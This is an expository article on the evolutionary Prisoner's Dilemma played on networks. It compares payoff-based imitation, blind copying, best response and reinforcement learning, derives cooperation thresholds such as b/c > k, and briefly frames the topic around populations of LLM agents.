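# Copying versus payoff in the networked Prisoner's Dilemma, and what the models predict for populations of AI agents

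## The game, the network and the ways an agent can change its mind

The evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on a network is a mathematical model of cooperation among agents who each deal with only a few of the others. Each agent occupies a point in the network, plays the same game with each of its neighbours, collects its earnings and occasionally reconsiders what it does. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May ran simulations in which agents on a square grid copied their highest-earning neighbour. Cooperation survived, even though the game rewards selfishness. The cooperators formed compact clusters that survived as long as the temptation to defect was not too large (Segovia-Martin, 2026, *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*).

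Later studies tried other networks and other update rules, and their results contradict one another. An update rule determines what an agent does next, based on the actions it has seen, the payoffs, or both. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, attribute the disagreement largely to differences in this rule.

The same question arises for software. Problems of cooperation increasingly involve machines, and *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* gives automated trading and self-driving cars as examples. An LLM agent is a large language model that someone prompts to choose actions on their behalf. It works from text, which can include what other agents have just done, and it may copy their actions whether or not those actions earned a good payoff. The agent's deployer, the person or organisation that chooses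 it, instructs it and can replace it, may also compare results and switch to whatever earned the highest payoff elsewhere. Or the agent may work out for itself which actions earn more. Whether the Prisoner's Dilemma models describe such a population depends on which of these happens, and how often.

### The game

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R. If both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then earns more by defecting whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Some papers, including *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*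 (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns defecting than by both cooperating.

Modellers usually fix some of the four numbers. In the "weak" version R is 1, P and S are both 0, and only T varies; a player who faces a defector then loses nothing by cooperating. Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2014), in *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation*, set T at 1.4 and vary P instead. With P at 0.05, an agent's earnings from one neighbour are:

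| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1.4 | 0.05 |

The donation game is a simpler form of the dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c, and a defector does neither. This makes R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Defecting saves c against any opponent, so the ratio b/c alone measures how hard the dilemma is. The game in the table is not a donation game, because defecting gains 0.4 against a cooperator but only 0.05 against a defector.

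### Play on a network

An agent with k neighbours has degree k. It picks one action, uses it against all of them and adds up the k payoffs. Suppose x of its neighbours cooperate. Then:

cooperating earns xR + (k − x)S

defecting earns xT + (k − x)P

Whatever its neighbours do, an agent's total payoff is higher if it defects, so the network does not remove the temptation to defect. But it can let some cooperators earn more than some defectors. With the payoffs in the table, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 4, while a defector with one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones earns 1.55. An onlooker who compared the two would conclude that cooperating earns more. In a large well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, all agents face the same mix of opponents, so defectors always earn more. When cooperation survives because cooperators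 on a fixed network mostly meet one another, this is called network reciprocity.

The outcome also depends on how payoffs are counted and when agents revise their strategies. If agents add up their payoffs, a hub (an agent with very many neighbours) tends to earn more because it plays more games, and Cimini and Sánchez note that its neighbours then tend to copy it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, use average payoffs instead, which removes this advantage. Agents may all revise at once or one at a time, and according to Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the two schedules produce fundamentally different patterns in space and time.

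Without payoffs, the game is a set of linked agents, each in one of two states that can spread along the links. Physicists have long used such models to study the spread of opinions. In their voter model, every agent holds opinion +1 or −1 and occasionally adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Vilone and colleagues apply this model to the game by letting +1 stand for cooperation and −1 for defection, so that copying a neighbour's action represents a response to social pressure.

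A link between two agents that take different actions is called an active link, and blind copying can change an agent's action only across such a link. When a connected network has no active links left, the population has reached consensus, which may as easily be universal defection as universal cooperation. The analogy with the voter model is limited because that model's two opinions are interchangeable, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma a population can agree on the worse option. An earlier paper, *Social and strategic imitation* (Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues, 2012), kept the symmetry by using a coordination game, in which two players earn 1 if they match and 0 if they do not, so both possible consensuses are equally good.

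### Update rules, by what an agent needs to know

Some rules need only the neighbours' actions. Under blind copying, also known as the voter rule, the agent picks a neighbour at random and does what that neighbour did:

chance of defecting next = (number of defecting neighbours) / k

Conformity uses the same information differently. The agent takes over the action that most of its neighbours use, whatever it earns. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas*, write it as

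chance of switching = 1 / (1 + exp((n − k/2) / K))

where n is the number of neighbours that share the agent's present action and K, which they set at 0.1, is the amount of noise. With K that small, an agent in the local minority almost always switches, an agent in the majority almost never does, and a tie gives even odds. Blind copying has no such threshold: a minority of one in four still wins a quarter of the time. Li (2023), in *An imitation model based on the majority*, combines the two ideas. The agent picks a random neighbour, as in the voter model, but copies it only if more of the agent's neighbours hold that neighbour's opinion than hold the agent's own.

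Other rules need the neighbours' payoffs as well. Write πᵢ for what the agent earned and πⱼ for what neighbour j earned. The bluntest of these rules is unconditional imitation, the one Nowak and May used:

copy the neighbour with the largest πⱼ if that πⱼ > πᵢ; otherwise change nothing

No chance enters, except perhaps to break ties. Under pairwise comparison, or the Fermi rule, the agent looks at one random neighbour and copies it with probability

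1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

The selection strength β sets how strongly a payoff difference affects the chance of being copied. At β = 0 the agent copies its neighbour with probability 1/2, whatever the payoffs. As β grows the rule approaches "copy if better", but at any finite β an agent sometimes copies a neighbour who earned less. Under proportional imitation, also called the replicator rule, the agent again looks at one random neighbour but copies it only if it earned more. It does so with probability (πⱼ − πᵢ)/Φ, where the constant Φ is large enough to keep the result below 1. In a large well-mixed population this rule reproduces the replicator equation, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory. For this reason, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, treat it as the baseline for judging what a network adds.

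The death-birth rule comes from biology. A random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their offspring. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also offers a reading in terms of learning, in which a random individual decides to revise and chooses among its neighbours' strategies in proportion to their fitness:

chance of copying neighbour j = Fⱼ / (sum of F over all neighbours)

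Fitness F is an increasing function of payoff. Wang and colleagues use F = exp(δπ), where δ is again the selection strength and π is the average payoff; in other models fitness is the payoff itself, shifted if necessary to avoid negative numbers. Definitions also differ on whether the agent is one of the candidates it can copy. Wang and colleagues leave it out, so it must take a neighbour's action, while Cimini and Sánchez, like Roca and colleagues, let it "copy" itself, which makes change slower.

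Wang and colleagues found a formula that contains several of these rules at once. An agent sees s randomly chosen neighbours and gives its own fitness Fᵢ a weight θ between 0 and 1. It copies neighbour j, one of those it sees, with probability

(1 − θ)Fⱼ / ((1 − θ) × (sum of F over the s neighbours) + θ s Fᵢ)

If the agent sees all its neighbours and gives itself no weight (s = k, θ = 0), this is the death-birth rule. If it sees one neighbour and weighs itself and that neighbour equally (s = 1, θ = ½), the expression reduces to Fⱼ/(Fⱼ + Fᵢ), which is the Fermi formula when fitness is exponential. If it sees one neighbour and gives itself no weight (s = 1, θ = 0), the fitness terms cancel. The agent then has nothing to compare, so success-based copying reduces to blindly copying that neighbour.

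Own-payoff choice involves no copying. An agent that plays a best response assumes its neighbours will repeat their latest actions, compares the two sums from the previous section, xR + (k − x)S for cooperating and xT + (k − x)P for defecting, and picks the action with the larger one. It has to know the payoff table and what its neighbours did, but not what they earned. In *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (2017), agents can still use best response when their neighbours' payoffs are hidden, but they can't use proportional imitation. The best response in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always to defect, so a population of strict best responders stops cooperating once everyone has revised their action. To get dynamics worth studying, Cimini and Sánchez give each agent a probability of cooperating that it can change only in small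 steps.

There is also a noisy version, the logit rule:

chance of defecting next = 1 / (1 + exp(−(π_D − π_C) / K))

Here π_D and π_C are what the agent itself would earn by defecting and by cooperating. The curve is the same as in the Fermi rule, with 1/K in place of β, but the logit rule uses the payoffs one agent could earn instead of the payoffs two agents have earned.

Reinforcement learning asks for less calculation. The agent repeats what turned out well and avoids what turned out badly. In the version that Cimini and Sánchez use, an agent with aspiration level A first computes a stimulus

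s = (πᵢ/k − A) / M

where M is the largest gap between A and any of the four payoffs, which keeps s between −1 and 1. If the agent has just cooperated, its probability p of cooperating then becomes

p + λs(1 − p) if s is positive, or p + λsp if s is negative

with λ as the learning rate. The aspiration level can itself drift towards recent earnings. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, argue that learning of this general kind explains how people play in experiments.

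Q-learning, the variant at the centre of the review by Zheng and colleagues, keeps a running score Q for each action a in each situation z and revises the score after every round:

Q(z, a) ← (1 − α)Q(z, a) + α(payoff + γ × best score available in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience displaces old, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score and occasionally tries one at random. The modeller decides what counts as a "situation", which may be only the agent's own last action or may include what the neighbours did.

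### Two labels for three kinds of rule

Researchers tend to sort these rules into two groups, but they do not all divide them the same way. Vilone and colleagues (2012, 2014) contrast "social" imitation with "strategic" behaviour, but their main strategic rule is unconditional imitation, which is also copying. They also describe their version of the death-birth rule as a weighted social imitation. Zheng and colleagues put all success-based copying under "imitation learning" and contrast it with reinforcement learning. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, make much the same distinction, calling rules that use other players' payoffs "extrinsic" and rules that use a player's own actual or possible payoffs "intrinsic". Cimini and Sánchez ask only whether a rule uses neighbours' payoffs, which puts blind copying in the same group as best response.

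"Imitation versus payoff" can mean blind copying versus success-based copying, or any copying versus choosing by one's own payoff. A result about one contrast may not hold for the other. Vilone and colleagues' mixing parameter q belongs to the first contrast. An agent copies blindly with probability q and uses a payoff-based rule with probability 1 − q, and in their case that rule always copies success.

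Copying success differs from choosing what pays because the copier relies on a result from someone else's circumstances. Foster and colleagues point out that when members of a population have different payoffs, an action that pays one player well may pay the copier badly. Under the Moran process, the well-mixed relative of the death-birth rule, the copier cannot refuse the action. The same mismatch can arise on a network even when all agents have the same payoff table, because they may have different neighbours.

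Copying also cannot introduce an action that nobody currently uses, which is why Szabó and Fáth call imitation "non-innovative". Once the last cooperator has gone, copying cannot bring cooperation back unless agents sometimes change their action at random. Best response and reinforcement learning can revive an unused action, though strict best response will never revive cooperation in this game.

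### A worked example with five agents

With the payoffs in the table above, a cooperator with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, earns 3. Its cooperating neighbours earn 4, 3 and 2. Its defecting neighbour is connected to two cooperators and two defectors, so it earns 2 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.05 = 2.9. It is the cooperator's turn to revise its strategy.

| Update rule | Calculation | Chance of turning to defection |
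|---|---|---|
| Blind copying | one neighbour in four defects | 25% |
| Conformity, K = 0.1 | 1/(1 + exp(10)) | below 0.01% |
| Unconditional imitation | the top earner, with 4, cooperates | 0 |
| Proportional imitation | the defector earned less than 3 | 0 |
| Pairwise comparison, β = 1 | ¼ × 1/(1 + exp(0.1)) | about 12% |
| Death-birth, fitness equal to payoff | 2.9/(4 + 3 + 2 + 2.9) | about 24% |
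| Best response | 3 × 1.4 + 0.05 = 4.25, against 3 | 100% |
| Logit rule, K = 1 | 1/(1 + exp(−1.25)) | about 78% |

Unconditional imitation and best response are both meant to pursue payoff, but here they give opposite answers. An imitator sees a defector with a payoff of 2.9 and a cooperator with 4, so it keeps cooperating. A best responder ignores both payoffs, calculates that defecting among three cooperators would earn it 4.25, and defects. The best responder is right about the next round, provided the neighbours do not react.

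Payoffs have little effect on the 12% chance under pairwise comparison. At β = 0, where payoffs don't count, the chance would be 12.5%, because the agent meets the defector a quarter of the time and then copies it with probability one half. The defector's slightly lower earnings account for the difference. At β = 10, the chance falls to about 7%.

Reinforcement learning has no single entry because the result depends on the payoff the agent expects. This cooperator earned 0.75 per neighbour. If it starts with a 0.80 probability of cooperating and has a learning rate of 0.5, that probability rises to 0.83 if it expected 0.5 per neighbour and falls to 0.70 if it expected 1. Under a mixed rule, in which the agent copies blindly with probability q and otherwise imitates the best earner, it switches to defection with probability 0.25q.

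If one of the defector's defecting neighbours, an agent the cooperator never meets, now starts to cooperate, the defector's earnings rise to 4.25, more than anyone else in view. The cooperator's chance of switching to defection then rises from 0 to 100% under unconditional imitation, and to about 19% under pairwise comparison. The chance stays at 25% under blind copying, and a best responder would have defected anyway.

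## Theory: when agents follow payoffs alone

In the five-agent example, the cooperator kept cooperating under unconditional imitation because a cooperating neighbour had earned more than the defector. Nowak and May's 1992 simulations showed that this can sustain cooperation indefinitely on a large grid.

### Clusters on a grid

Nowak and May used the weak version of the game. Each agent played against its eight neighbours and itself. Then all agents simultaneously adopted the action of the highest scorer in their neighbourhood.

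Under these rules a small group of cooperators can expand. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator earns 4, counting the game with itself, while a defector beside the block touches at most two cooperators and earns 2T. If T is below 2, the defector's best-earning neighbour is a cooperator, so the defector switches to cooperating. Defectors can expand too. At the corner of a large defecting block, a defector touches five cooperators and earns 5T, while a cooperator with only cooperators around it earns 9. The corner therefore advances if T is above 1.8. Between 1.8 and 2, clusters of both kinds grow, collide and break up. The pattern never settles, but the share of cooperators stays close to 0.318 from almost any starting arrangement.

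Segovia-Martin returned to this model in 2026 to find out which clusters sustain cooperation as T rises. In the simulations, agents did not play against themselves. Each run used a grid of 100 by 100 agents, about half of them cooperating at the start, and there were 1,000 runs for each value of T. In a three-by-three block of cooperators, the centre agent earns 8, those in the middle of a side earn 5 and those at the corners earn 3. The best-placed defector outside the block touches three cooperators and earns 3T. When T is below 5/3, the defector earns less than the 5 earned in the middle of a side, and the block grows. When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the defector earns more than the cooperators on the block's edge but less than the centre agent, which they all touch. They keep copying the centre agent, and the block neither grows nor shrinks.

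The share of agents cooperating on the grid stayed high up to a T of about 1.55, then fell to 43% at 1.60, 21% at 1.65 and about 0.02% at 1.67. Above 5/3, only solid rectangles of cooperators at least three agents wide survived. Segovia-Martin attributes the fall to a shortage of these rectangles, since the rectangles themselves remain stable. Most of the growth at lower T comes from irregular clusters, which stall or dissolve from about 1.60. Each run stopped after 100 rounds, when dozens of clusters were still growing at T = 1.66, so longer runs might show more cooperation just below 5/3.

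The same rule sustains much less cooperation on a random network in which every agent also has eight neighbours. Two neighbours of the same agent are rarely linked to each other, so cooperators can't form compact blocks. Cooperation fell from about 92% at T = 1.10 to 19% at 1.45, and to roughly 0.1% from 1.55 upwards. The cooperators that survived were mostly in stars, in which a central cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours. The centre earns 8, so its neighbours keep copying it. An incomplete star often fails to recruit its missing members. If only three of the centre's neighbours cooperate, it earns 3, while a defecting neighbour linked to one other cooperator earns 2T, which is more than 3 once T passes 1.5. Stray cooperators thus hinder the star's growth by raising the payoffs of the defectors next to it.

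The outcome also depends on when agents revise their strategies. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reran Nowak and May's model with a single defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators. When all agents revised at once, the simulation reproduced the published pattern. When agents revised one at a time, each reacting to the current scores, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. Every starting arrangement that included a defector ended the same way. Huberman and Glance argued that social systems seldom have a clock that makes everyone act together. They also let agents react to out-of-date scores, and found that more cooperation survived when the delays were longer.

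Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994, as *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) recounts. They scattered the agents irregularly, let chance affect who copied whom, and let agents update their strategies at different times. The symmetrical patterns disappeared, but cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of T. Clusters of cooperators can therefore survive without simultaneous updating, although the timing of updates can decide the outcome for particular payoffs.

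A little inconsistency in copying can help cooperation. In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009), agents mix unconditional imitation, which copies the best earner, with proportional imitation in a harsher game (T = 1.1, S = −0.7). Either rule alone ends in full defection, but a wide range of mixtures leads to almost full cooperation. Unconditional imitation tends to produce straight borders between cooperators and defectors, and in this game defectors win along a straight border. An occasional move under proportional imitation makes the border uneven. Some of the resulting arrangements cause nearby defectors to switch the next time they copy the best earner, and the cooperators gain a row.

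### Who competes with whom

Simulations give results for one set of payoffs at a time. To get a formula, theorists usually assume weak selection, which means that payoffs only slightly affect whom agents copy. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, write fitness as 1 − w + w × payoff, with w close to 0. They then consider a single cooperator placed at random among N − 1 defectors. If payoffs had no effect, cooperation would eventually take over the population with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that. In a population of 100 the baseline is 1%, so selection can favour cooperation even if a lone cooperator dies out nearly every time.

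For the donation game on large networks where everyone has k neighbours, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the death-birth rule favours cooperation when

b/c > k

Pairwise comparison never favours it, and a ring shows why. Suppose that each agent has two neighbours, that a long row of cooperators meets a long row of defectors, and that b = 3 and c = 1. The four agents nearest the border then earn:

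| Agent | Cooperating neighbours | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator behind the border | 2 | 2b − 2c = 4 |
| Cooperator at the border | 1 | b − 2c = 1 |
| Defector at the border | 1 | b = 3 |
| Defector behind the border | 0 | 0 |

Under the death-birth rule, an agent that revises ignores its own earnings and chooses which of its two neighbours to copy. If the border defector revises, it compares the border cooperator, which earns 1, with the defector behind it, which earns 0. If the border cooperator revises, it compares the cooperator behind it, which earns 4, with the border defector, which earns 3. In both cases the cooperator earns b − 2c more than the defector, so the border tends to move into the defectors' territory.

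Under pairwise comparison, the border can move only when the two agents on either side of it compare payoffs, and there the defector leads 3 to 1. Raising b doesn't narrow the gap, because each agent has exactly one cooperating neighbour, so both receive the same benefit and only the cooperator bears the cost of cooperating.

With more neighbours, clusters take complicated shapes, and Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation that tracks only pairs of neighbours. A cooperator and a defector that both neighbour the revising agent each have k − 1 other neighbours. Because copying makes neighbours alike, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among those k − 1 than the defector has. The revising agent treats both the same, so it doesn't affect the difference between their payoffs. The cooperator gains b from the extra cooperator but gives up kc by cooperating with its k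 neighbours, so it leads by b − kc, which is positive when b/c exceeds k.

Under pairwise comparison, the cooperator and the defector are each other's neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also receives b from the cooperator it is competing with. These benefits cancel, so the defector's payoff is higher by kc.

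If an agent under the death-birth rule counts itself as one of the candidates, the condition rises to b/c > k + 2, because a defector at the border earns more than a cooperator there and so is less likely to change. On the ring, b/c must then exceed 4, so the payoffs in the table no longer meet the condition.

Biologists also use a birth-death rule, under which an agent reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Here too the cooperator and defector at the border compete directly, and selection never favours cooperation. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) showed in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that this holds for every starting arrangement of cooperators on a network where all agents have the same number of neighbours. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured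 Populations*, Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) find the contrast with the death-birth rule troubling, because the two rules differ only in the order of birth and death, and natural populations follow neither order strictly.

The order of birth and death does not by itself determine whether cooperation can have the advantage. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also covers two rules under which fitness affects who dies instead of who reproduces. In one, a random agent reproduces and its offspring replaces a neighbour, with unfit neighbours more likely to be replaced. The condition for cooperation is then the same as under the death-birth rule, even though birth comes first. In the other, an agent dies first, with unfit agents more likely to die, and a random neighbour fills its place. Cooperation never has the advantage under this rule. Across all four rules, cooperation can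 have the advantage only if the neighbours of a single agent compete on fitness, either to reproduce or to survive.

### Small networks and irregular ones

The condition b/c > k assumes a population much larger than k. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the quantities from which the threshold for a finite population follows. If all N agents have k neighbours and use the death-birth rule, selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds

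(N − 2) / (N/k − 2)

provided that the denominator is positive. With 100 agents the threshold is 98/23, or about 4.3, at k = 4, and 98/8 = 12.25 at k = 10.

| Neighbours per agent | Threshold, N = 100 | Threshold, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.18 |
| 20 | 32.67 | 20.79 |
| 50 | none | 55.44 |

In a population of 100, the denominator reaches zero at k = 50, and at that k or higher no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. A well-connected small group behaves much like a well-mixed population. Ohtsuki and colleagues saw the same tendency in simulations with a million runs per data point. Cooperation needed a ratio somewhat above k, and the gap was smaller with 500 agents than with 100.

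The threshold depends only on N and k, so it is the same for a grid and a random network if every agent has eight neighbours. Segovia-Martin found a large difference between those two networks under unconditional imitation. Weak selection and fitness-proportional choice remove much of the advantage that compact blocks have when agents always copy the top earner.

For games other than the donation game, the pair approximation gives a condition in all four payoffs. On large networks a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators if

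(k + 1)R + (k − 1)S > (k − 1)T + (k + 1)P

The earlier example used the payoffs R = 1, S = 0, T = 1.4 and P = 0.05. With these payoffs and four neighbours, the left side is 5 and the right side is 4.45, so cooperation has the advantage. With five neighbours, the two sides are 6 and 5.9, so cooperation keeps its advantage, but it loses it with six.

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, extended the death-birth result to networks of any shape, including networks with strong and weak links. Their threshold is

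(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

The times t₁, t₂ and t₃ are defined by random walks along the network's links. For each n, tₙ is the average time until two walks meet if they start at the two ends of a path of n random steps. The path begins at an agent chosen at random, with a probability that rises with its number of links. Each walk traces an agent's action back to the neighbour it copied, then to the neighbour that one had copied, and so on. When two walks meet, the two agents' actions have a common source. Allen and colleagues prove that the meeting time equals the expected time during which the two agents take different actions.

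The threshold comes from comparing a cooperator with an agent two steps away, because these two compete whenever the agent between them revises. The rival sometimes cooperates too and pays the same cost, so the cooperator's extra cost is c multiplied by t₂, the time during which the two differ. The cooperator's neighbours are one step from it, and the rival's neighbours are three steps from it. Agents further away differ from the cooperator for longer, so the cooperator usually has more cooperating neighbours than the rival, and its extra benefit is b(t₃ − t₁). Cooperation has the advantage if this exceeds ct₂, which cannot happen for any b if t₃ is no larger than t₁.

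A computer can find the threshold for any given network by solving a set of linear equations for the meeting times. Without weak selection, no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. In simulations, the formula remained accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%.

Small changes to a network can change the threshold a lot. A star, in which every agent is linked only to the centre, never supports cooperation. An odd number of steps always leads from the centre to an outer agent or from an outer agent to the centre, so t₃ equals t₁. Linking two large stars at their centres gives a threshold of 5/2, while linking an outer agent of one to an outer agent of the other gives 3. Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 71% of them, a large enough benefit could give cooperation the advantage. The threshold in those networks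 was always above the average degree, but it varied widely among networks with the same average degree.

Cooperation does best where agents have strong ties in pairs. The threshold depends on how likely a neighbour is to pick an agent back when each picks in proportion to the strength of its ties. With k equal ties the chance is 1/k, which again gives the condition b/c > k. If everyone instead has one close partner, with a tie ten times as strong as each of its four other ties, the threshold in a large population is 14²/104, or about 1.9, compared with 5 if all five ties were equal.

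More recent models use the same method. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) starts from the probability that cooperation would take over if payoffs had no effect, and adds a small correction proportional to −cΦ_c + bΦ_b. Both Φ_c and Φ_b are calculated from random walks on the network. Their ratio, Φ_c/Φ_b, is the threshold at which selection starts to help cooperation, but it doesn't show how much selection helps. For this reason, *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns against ranking networks by their thresholds alone, using two irregular networks of 50 agents as worked examples.

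### Hubs

In a scale-free network, most agents have few neighbours and a handful have very many. Work by Santos and Pacheco in 2005 made such networks a leading explanation of cooperation, and *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma* (Takesue, 2017) describes how clusters of cooperators form around the hubs. The explanation depends on adding up each agent's payoffs across all its neighbours. Suppose that T is 1.4 in the weak game and that a cooperating hub has 50 neighbours, 20 of whom cooperate. One of the defecting neighbours has three neighbours, of whom only the hub cooperates. The hub earns 20 and this defector earns 1.4, so the defector will probably copy the hub, which then earns more. Neighbours also copy a defecting hub, but each one that does so reduces the hub's earnings.

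If agents compare average payoffs instead, the hub earns 0.4 per game and the defector 0.47, so the hub loses its advantage. Masuda showed in 2007 that charging agents for each game can have the same effect. Subtracting 0.5 from every payoff keeps the four payoffs in the same order, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the hub plays 50 games and now earns 20 − 25 = −5, while the defector plays three and earns 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1. On a network where everyone has the same degree, the charge would have no effect because it would lower all totals equally.

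Hubs also need to be the ones others copy. Takesue simulated a fixed scale-free network of 1,000 agents, using total payoffs and the Fermi formula throughout, and changed only the direction of copying. Cooperation did best when a random agent picked a random neighbour and considered copying it. Hubs have many neighbours, so they were often the ones picked. When the neighbour considered copying the agent instead, hubs did much of the copying and had trouble staying cooperative, and cooperation survived only for a narrow range of T. A third version, which picked a random link and then randomly chose which end copied the other, gave intermediate results. On a fixed random network where everyone had the same number of neighbours, all three versions produced the same amount of cooperation.

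### Rules that ignore the neighbours' earnings

These differences concern agents that all use their neighbours' payoffs in some way. Cimini and Sánchez compared such agents with agents that don't, testing every rule on the same game and networks. Four of the networks had 1,000 agents with an average of ten neighbours: a lattice, a random network, a scale-free network, and a random network whose links changed after every round to represent a well-mixed population. The other two were real networks, one of e-mail contacts at a university and one of users of an encryption program.

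Each agent had a probability of cooperating, which began anywhere between 0 and 1, so that about half of all actions were cooperative at first. Under the imitation rules an agent took over a neighbour's probability, usually after every ten rounds. Cimini and Sánchez varied T between 1 and 2 and S between −1 and 0, with R at 1 and P at 0. Their detailed results are for T = 1.5:

| Update rule | S = −0.5 | S = 0 |
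|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation, or Fermi rule with little noise | mostly full defection; some cooperation around hubs | cooperation on fixed networks, most on scale-free ones |
| Death-birth (including oneself), or unconditional imitation | cooperation on all fixed networks, in differing amounts | the same |
| Blind copying | the starting average, on every network | the same |
| Best response in small steps | full defection on every network | a slow decline, much the same on every type of network |
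| Reinforcement learning, aspiration level halfway between P and R | about 30–40% cooperation, on every network | much the same |

The network made a difference only under rules in which agents compare their payoffs with their neighbours'. This fits how clusters of cooperators work. Cooperators in a cluster earn well, and the cluster holds or grows because agents at its edge see those earnings and copy the cooperators. If agents ignore others' earnings, a cluster can't hold or grow this way.

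Reinforcement learners kept cooperating about a third of the time even without network reciprocity. When they aspired to more than R, they cooperated about half the time, because mutual defection fell so far short of their aspirations that they kept abandoning it. When their aspirations adapted to experience, they settled between P and R, and the shape of the network again made no difference. Blind copying favours neither action, so cooperation averaged over many runs stays at its starting level, although a single run can end almost anywhere. Mixing blind copying with payoff-based rules changes the dynamics, as the next section shows.

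Cimini and Sánchez conclude that networks generally stop helping cooperation once agents ignore their neighbours' payoffs. They tested three rules of this kind, averaging results over ten runs, to try to explain why experiments with people had found no effect of the network. Each agent's tendency to cooperate stayed fixed between updates. No agent responded directly to how many neighbours had just cooperated or followed the local majority, so the results don't show how a network affects agents that do either.

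## Theory: adding blind copying to payoff-based updating

Cimini and Sánchez gave every agent the same rule throughout a run. In practice, an agent may compare earnings at one revision and blindly copy a neighbour at the next. Vilone and colleagues modelled this by having agents copy blindly with probability q and use unconditional imitation otherwise. In 2012 they applied this mixture to a coordination game, where its effect is easier to see because neither action is better than the other.

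### Two equally good actions

In this game, an agent earns 1 for each neighbour whose action it matches. Vilone and colleagues had one randomly chosen agent revise its action at a time, and tracked the share of active links.

| Network | Blind copying alone | Unconditional imitation alone | Any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line or square grid | slow consensus | freezes with both actions in use | consensus |
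| Everyone linked to everyone | both actions persist | consensus almost at once | consensus |
| Random or scale-free | both actions persist | freezes with both actions in use | consensus |

Where the table shows both actions persisting, a finite population eventually reaches consensus by chance, but the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of agents.

On random and scale-free networks, then, the two rules succeed only in combination. Unconditional imitation quickly creates local majorities, because agents in the majority earn more and their neighbours copy them. It then stops wherever two such regions meet and no agent has a better-earning neighbour who acts differently. Blind copying keeps these borders moving but does not tend to favour the larger side. When the rules are mixed, unconditional imitation turns the small advantages created by this movement into majorities.

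Beyond a certain population size, adding agents hardly changed how long the mixture took to settle. The time was shortest at an intermediate value of q, which differed between networks. Vilone and colleagues found such an optimum on random networks with an average of 9 and 14 neighbours and on two scale-free networks, measuring the time until fewer than 1% of links were active. The share of active links fell exponentially when q was above the optimum. Below it, the share fell as a power of time, more slowly for smaller q, so a population that almost always compares earnings can stay divided for a very long time.

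The freezing comes from unconditional imitation on sparse networks, and other payoff-based rules largely avoid it. Raducha and San Miguel (2022), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, ran the same game without blind copying among 1,000 agents, each with the same number of neighbours. Under unconditional imitation, some runs reached consensus once each agent had 15 neighbours, but others still froze at 60. The number of neighbours needed rose slowly with population size. Under proportional imitation, four neighbours were enough for consensus. Best response also reached consensus from four neighbours upwards, although it sometimes failed when the number was small and odd.

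### Why the mixture reaches consensus

Vilone and colleagues explain the result with a simplified network made of cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Each agent has n neighbours inside its clique and αn outside it, and takes one of two actions, A or B. The share of agents taking action A is ρᵢ in clique i and ρ in the whole population.

An agent that copies blindly picks a neighbour outside its clique with probability α/(1 + α). Copying within the clique changes nothing on average, so blind copying pulls each clique towards the population's average:

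rate of change of ρᵢ under blind copying = α/(1 + α) × (ρ − ρᵢ)

Under unconditional imitation the earnings decide. A member that takes action A earns about nρᵢ from its clique and αnρ from outside, while a member that takes B earns n(1 − ρᵢ) and αn(1 − ρ). Action A earns more if

ρᵢ − ½ + α(ρ − ½) > 0

In that case members who revise switch to A, and ρᵢ grows at the rate 1 − ρᵢ. Otherwise they switch to B, and ρᵢ shrinks at the rate ρᵢ. The mixture adds the two effects, with weights q and 1 − q.

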